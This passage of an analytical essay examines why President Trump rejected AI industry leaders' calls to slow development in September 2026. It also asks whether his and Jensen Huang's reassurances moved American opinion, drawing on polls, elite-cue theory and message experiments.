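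The evidence that Trump emboldened Huang is also weak. Huang sounded more extreme after the call than on the day of it, but a few days after the CBS interview he told Ezra Klein that some laboratories might have to shut down, and on 29 September he signed a document calling for outside audits. If the president's support made him bolder, the effect did not last. He also had a business reason to reassure people. Nvidia's shares fell 3.4 per cent on 14 September as investors worried that a slowdown would reduce spending on AI. A fall of that size is worth $170 billion at the $5 trillion valuation Nvidia reached in 2025.

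Money probably explains more than either man's influence on the other, since Huang sells the chips and Trump wants the economic growth. Rugaber and colleagues note that spending on data centres has sped up the economy and lifted the stock market, and Trump told Huang by phone that AI was "the oil of the next 20, 25 years". Money also helps explain why the executives disagree, because a slowdown could save the laboratories money while reducing Nvidia's sales.

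Trump's words are consistent with concern about rivalry with China, but that rivalry does not explain why he and the company leaders disagreed. Amodei also takes it seriously, and has pressed for tighter limits on chip exports to China, but he still wanted a slower pace. That month, Trump's government agreed with China to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, although he said he had not wanted to do anything because America was ahead.

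Party politics is the weakest explanation for Trump's refusal. He was not on the ballot himself, and if he had been following his party's interest in the coming election, Republican lawmakers should have been glad to repeat his position, but those who spoke to MS NOW avoided it.

These events are strong evidence against the popular theory that the White House does whatever the AI industry asks. The heads of three leading laboratories asked for a slowdown and did not get it. One of them was Musk, who had spent more than $250 million helping to elect Trump and other Republicans in 2024. Access to the president seems to help a company most when he already shares its goals.

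The executives' warnings may still have had some effect. Within 15 days, Trump went from calling the whole thing a hoax to signing an accord on auditors and possible laws. The accord includes outside checks, which Amodei and Huang had both supported, and leaves out the slowdown they disagreed about. But the White House meeting was also meant to calm voters' fears five weeks before an election, so the timing doesn't show how much of the change was due to the executives and how much to the voters.

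Huang's resignation from Nvidia on 12 November allows a weak further test of whether Trump's refusal depended on his advice. If it did, Trump might soften his position now that someone else runs the company, and Clayton's report will give him an early opportunity to do so. The result would still be ambiguous, because Huang can continue to advise Trump by phone. White House call records and drafts of the president's posts would be better evidence, but the public cannot request them until 2034, five years after his term ends.

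## What the public believes and whether leaders' words change it

President Trump called the fear of AI a hoax in September 2026, and Jensen Huang said there was no chance of AI ending the world by 2030. Both were talking to voters as well as officials. Most American voters were already worried about AI, and it is hard to tell whether the two men changed anyone's mind.

### American opinion in the autumn of 2026

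From 24 to 28 September, the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research (AP-NORC) polled 2,140 American adults. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 per cent thought AI was developing too quickly and 8 per cent too slowly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) adds that about eight in ten called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China, which is Trump's main reason for refusing to slow AI development.

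Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 38 per cent of Americans said they were very concerned, and another 35 per cent somewhat concerned, when asked "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Someone who thinks the chance is one in a thousand could reasonably answer "somewhat", so the total of 73 per cent does not show that most people expect a catastrophe.

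A *Politico* poll that month asked about likelihood instead. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that about two-thirds of the more than 2,000 adults polled saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, while 22 per cent thought the risk was very small or nonexistent.

Quinnipiac also found that 86 per cent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". People often support a rule until they hear its drawbacks, so this is stronger evidence of support than answers to a question that mentions only safety. When asked which worried them more, 52 per cent chose people using AI to do harm and 33 per cent chose autonomous agents. In his 2023 essay, Marc Andreessen accepted the danger of people using AI to do harm but dismissed the danger from autonomous agents.

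Other polls found similar support for regulation. A Reuters/Ipsos poll published on 7 October found that most voters wanted new rules and thought Trump's administration and Congress were not taking the risks seriously enough (Political Wire, 2026, *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously*). In September, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* put support for regulation at nearly two-thirds of voters. This support predates Amodei's call for a slowdown. In May, 77 per cent of registered voters told Fox News that it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address the issue (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*).

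### Different questions, similar answers

Max Roser (2026), founder of the research site Our World in Data, checked whether these results depend on the wording. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* compares five surveys conducted between March and October. The wording greatly affected the size of each group, but negative answers outnumbered positive ones in all five surveys. When the Pew Research Center offered a middle answer in June, 37 per cent took it, leaving 52 per cent "more concerned than excited" and 9 per cent more excited than concerned. When Quinnipiac asked in March whether AI would do more harm or good in people's daily lives, 55 per cent said harm and 34 per cent said good.

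Roser included only surveys that chose people at random. He left out opt-in polls, which anyone can join, because their results can be very biased. In one such poll, 20 per cent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew asked a random sample the same question, 3 per cent agreed.

Concern rose sharply after the launch of ChatGPT and has hardly changed since. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) shows that the share of adults who were more concerned than excited rose from 38 per cent in 2022 to 52 per cent in 2023, and has stayed between 50 and 52 per cent in every survey since. Quinnipiac's figure for "more harm than good" was 53 per cent in September, almost the same as in March, although the attack on Hugging Face, Amodei's essay and Trump's reply all came in between. However, Semafor reported that in a survey by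 Gallup and Bentley University, the share who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31 per cent to nearly 40 per cent in a year.

A 2026 survey of 32 countries by the polling company Ipsos found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI and people in Europe and North America more nervous. In Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*, 35 per cent of Americans called AI's present effect on society negative and 10 per cent positive, while most thought it was mixed. However, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) describes pessimism about jobs and inequality across 37 countries.

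### How people borrow opinions

Few people have time to study AI policy, so many rely on someone they trust. In political science, an elite cue is a signal from a prominent person that others use as a shortcut. Telling voters that Trump opposes a slowdown gives them a cue, which is different from framing the issue, for example by describing AI as a race with China.

John Zaller set out the standard theory in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). A message can change someone's opinion only if they hear it and then accept it. People who follow politics closely hear more messages, but they are better at rejecting those from the other side. Attentive voters therefore tend to agree when leaders of both parties agree, but they split along party lines when the leaders do.

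In *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019), Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope tested how far Republicans would follow Trump. They told randomly chosen people that he supported a policy, sometimes a liberal one and sometimes a conservative one. Many Republicans became more supportive of the policy in both cases, especially those who knew little about politics. If Trump can move his supporters in either direction on other issues, he can presumably move some of them on AI.

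The president had less favourable conditions in September 2026, though. More than a dozen Republican lawmakers publicly disagreed with him, and so did Elon Musk, whom many Republicans admire. According to Zaller's theory, Republicans should be less likely to follow the president when they get mixed signals from their own side.

### Did Republicans follow Trump?

The earliest evidence comes from *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September, just after Trump's phone call with Huang. Asked "Which do you prioritize most when it comes to AI?", 73 per cent of Republicans chose safety and 18 per cent chose innovation. The figures are in an unusual layout, but the Republican column must be the one in which 77 per cent approved of Trump's work as president.

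The published results do not name the pollster. They are formatted like a June poll from the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation (AIPI (2026)), but this is not enough to identify who ran the poll.

Many Republicans in the September poll did not seem to know Trump's position, so they could hardly have been following it. Only 42 per cent said he put innovation first, while 28 per cent said he put safety first and 30 per cent were unsure.

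Three YouGov polls help with the comparison over time. In May, YouGov (2026) found that 68 per cent of Republicans thought AI development was too fast, and in July it put the share who said "too quickly" at 56 per cent. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) asked from 18 to 21 September how serious the risks were. The table compares these results with those from Pew, AP-NORC and the unnamed pollster.

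| Poll in 2026 | Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 9–11 May | Too fast | 77% | 68% | 9 |
| Pew, 22–28 June | More concerned than excited | 56% | 49% | 7 |
| YouGov, July | Too quickly | 68% | 56% | 12 |
| *Trump and AI*, 15–16 September | Safety over innovation | 80% | 73% | 7 |
| YouGov, 18–21 September | Risks are very serious | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | Too fast | 76% | 54% | 22 |

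The gap between the parties was much larger in the last two polls, as one would expect if some Republicans had followed Trump. Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain this. AP-NORC (2026) found a gap of 22 points, with margins of error of 4.7 points for Republicans and 4.3 for Democrats, so the true gap is probably between about 16 and 28 points.

But the questions differ, and "very serious" is a stronger answer than "too fast". The May YouGov poll and the AP-NORC poll used nearly the same question, but YouGov recruits volunteers while AP-NORC selects people at random. AP-NORC also counts independents who lean towards a party as members of it.

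Small differences in the answers offered also affect poll results. Between May and July, the share of Americans who told YouGov that AI was moving too fast seemed to fall from 71 to 63 per cent. But everyone in the May poll picked one of three speeds, while about 11 per cent in July did not. Excluding those people raises the July figure to 63 ÷ 89, or 71 per cent, the same as in May.

The parties' views had also been changing for years. According to Pew Research Center (2025), concern among Republicans fell by 9 points between 2023 and 2025 to 50 per cent, so it must have started at about 59. Over the same period, concern among Democrats rose from 46 to 51 per cent. By June 2026, Republicans were at 49 per cent and Democrats were at 56. National opinion looked stable only because the two parties moved in opposite directions.

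Republicans may have followed Trump gradually over that period, as he replaced President Biden's safety order and praised the industry. In a May poll reported by The Washington Times (2026), 44 per cent of Republicans said their opinion of AI had become more positive in the past year. They may also trust any government run by their own party. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that the parties had swapped places on whether the government could regulate AI effectively, which a change of president could explain without any speech about AI.

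Even if the whole difference between May and late September was real, 54 per cent of Republicans still thought AI was developing too fast after Trump had called the danger a hoax. Approval of his handling of AI did not improve either. A poll published by Puck (2026) put it at 30 per cent of voters in July, and AP-NORC put it at 31 per cent of adults in September.

### Why polls cannot isolate a speech

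A common way to estimate the effect of a cue is to compare the change among Republicans with the change among Democrats, who have little reason to follow Trump. With the May YouGov poll as "before" and the AP-NORC poll as "after", this gives

(54 − 68) − (76 − 77) = −13 points

This would be a good estimate if the two parties' views would otherwise have changed by the same amount, and if switching pollsters affected both equally. The first assumption is doubtful because they had been moving in opposite directions since 2023. Some Democrats may also have become more worried because Trump was not, and the calculation would wrongly count their reaction as Republicans following him.

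The effect of any one speech was also unusually hard to isolate in September. Within about ten days, Jacob Coxon left Anthropic with a warning, Amodei asked for a slowdown, Trump and Huang dismissed predictions of doom, and the president announced an AI Force. A Republican who became less worried might have been responding to Trump, Huang or neither. In the overall result, a Republican who became more worried because of Amodei would cancel out one whom Trump had reassured.

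A modest effect would be hard to detect in any case. If 30 per cent of Republicans heard Trump's remark and it changed the minds of one in ten of them, Republican opinion would move by 3 points. AP-NORC interviewed 669 Republicans, but a pollster would need to interview about 4,400 before the remark and another 4,400 afterwards to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a change that small, even with perfectly random samples.

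Interviewing the same people twice would help, since a researcher could see whose views changed and ask what they had heard. But people who watch Trump's speeches also differ in other ways from those who don't. Experiments avoid this problem because researchers choose at random who receives a message, so the groups are otherwise alike on average.

### Experiments with messages about AI

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, used this method to test the claim that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines that described AI as a catastrophic risk, emphasised its immediate harms or promoted its benefits.

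Reading headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms such as bias, which concerned them much more throughout. This is good evidence against the distraction argument as a claim about public concern, although companies or legislators might still neglect present problems. It also shows that messages can change how people see AI's risks. But reading headlines once in a survey is different from hearing reassurance from someone like Huang, or years of argument on television.

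Messages can also change support for laws. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier study by Heinrich and Witko in which framing AI as a threat to jobs increased support for regulation among people who knew more about technology. Huang's argument that AI creates jobs might have the opposite effect on the same people, but that would need a separate test, because bad news often affects people more than good news.

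Lundgren and Tallberg (July 2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025 about the AI policies they want. In a conjoint experiment, participants chose between pairs of imaginary proposals for governing AI, whose features varied at random. A proposal could promote innovation or safety, give authority to governments or technology companies, and operate nationally or internationally. The random variation let the researchers measure how much each feature affected people's choices.

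Safety mattered most. People chose a proposal about 56 per cent of the time when it put safety first and about 44 per cent when it put innovation first. The other two features had about a quarter as much effect. Americans strongly preferred safety and favoured government authority over self-regulation by companies, but had no clear preference between national and international rules. In China, the preference for safety was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

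Left-wing and right-wing participants wanted similar kinds of rules, which suggests that AI was not yet an ordinary partisan issue at the time of the survey. However, the proposals were hypothetical and did not come from a politician. A Republican who supports a safety proposal in the abstract might reject it after learning that Trump opposes it.

Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who saw AI as riskier had a stronger preference for safety. A leader who made AI seem less dangerous might therefore weaken support for safety rules, but the study does not show this, because they measured how risky people thought AI was and did not try to change it.

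An experiment on Huang's words would show one group his "0% chance" statement and another group a neutral text about AI. A third group could read the same reassurance from an unnamed speaker, to separate the effect of the argument from the effect of Huang's name. The researchers would then ask everyone about the risk and a specific law, and ask again weeks later, because a single message's effects often fade.

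### An analogy from climate technology

Research on climate change offers an analogy for Eric Schmidt's and Sam Altman's promises that AI will solve big problems. Some environmentalists have long feared that people who hear about a technical remedy for warming will lose interest in cutting emissions. Researchers have tested this by telling randomly chosen people about such remedies.

In *The influence of learning about carbon dioxide removal (CDR) on support for mitigation policies*, Campbell-Arvai and colleagues (2017) told some of 984 American adults about methods of removing carbon dioxide from the air. They found that learning about some of these methods made climate change seem less threatening, which in turn reduced support for cutting emissions. The pattern was stronger among conservatives. Reading about planting forests, however, did not make the threat seem smaller.

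*Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts* (Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz, 2016) found almost the opposite in Germany. The researchers told some participants about a plan to cool the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere, then let everyone spend real money on offsetting emissions. Those who had learned about the plan spent more. They may have found it alarming, or concluded that climate change must be serious if scientists were considering it.

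Together, the two studies suggest that a promised remedy reassures people only if they find it attractive. Altman's promise of abundant clean energy probably resembles carbon removal more than spraying particles. The analogy applies less well to reassurance about AI's own dangers, because carbon removal addresses a danger that comes from something else, whereas Huang and Altman have to reassure people about the technology they are selling.

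### Why reassurance may fail

Few Americans trust the technology leaders who reassure them about AI. Quinnipiac found that 24 per cent had "a lot" or "some" trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 45 per cent had none. In the Gallup and Bentley survey that Semafor reported, 27 per cent trusted businesses to use AI responsibly.

Tech leaders' reassurances could still persuade the minority who trust AI companies. Bullock and colleagues found in a 2023 survey that people who trusted AI companies more were less likely to support slowing AI or banning some kinds of it. This is only a correlation. Trust may make people accept the industry's arguments, or people who already like AI may be more likely to trust the companies that make it.

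The government also lacks public trust on AI. According to The Next Web (2026), Pew found that 67 per cent of Americans had little or no confidence that the government could regulate AI effectively. Officials would therefore struggle to convince the public that everything is under control, but the same distrust could persuade some voters that a new regulator would not help. Opponents of regulation could gain more by arguing that a particular law would fail than by arguing that AI is safe.

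People also judge AI by their own experience, which is not always reassuring. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports a Gallup study in which people in wealthy countries with many daily users tended to be more afraid of what AI would do, a pattern Gallup called the "Paradox of the Worried West". Comparing countries cannot show that using AI makes people afraid, since rich countries differ in many other ways, but the pattern counts against the hope that people will stop worrying once they try the technology.

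Reassurance about extinction does not address some fears about AI. Ron Theusch, a truck driver from Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that he could picture self-driving trucks running on the motorway day and night. His main concern was losing his job. Huang's prediction that the world will need more software engineers and a promise that humanity will survive until 2030 offer him little comfort.

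Reassuring the public is even harder when industry leaders publicly contradict each other, as Huang and Amodei did in September 2026. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) analysed newspaper articles and social media posts and interviewed AI professionals. They identified whether to slow down or speed up as one of the main disputes through which people make sense of AI. Neither side can simply tell people to trust the experts when experts publicly disagree about this.

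Americans seem more willing to believe the warnings. In the *Politico* poll, only 26 per cent thought AI leaders were warning of extinction as a marketing stunt, and Landymore concluded that the public was largely "buying" what they said. But people who agree with Amodei may not have been persuaded by him. Pew found that most of the rise in concern had happened by 2023, three years before he asked the industry to slow down.
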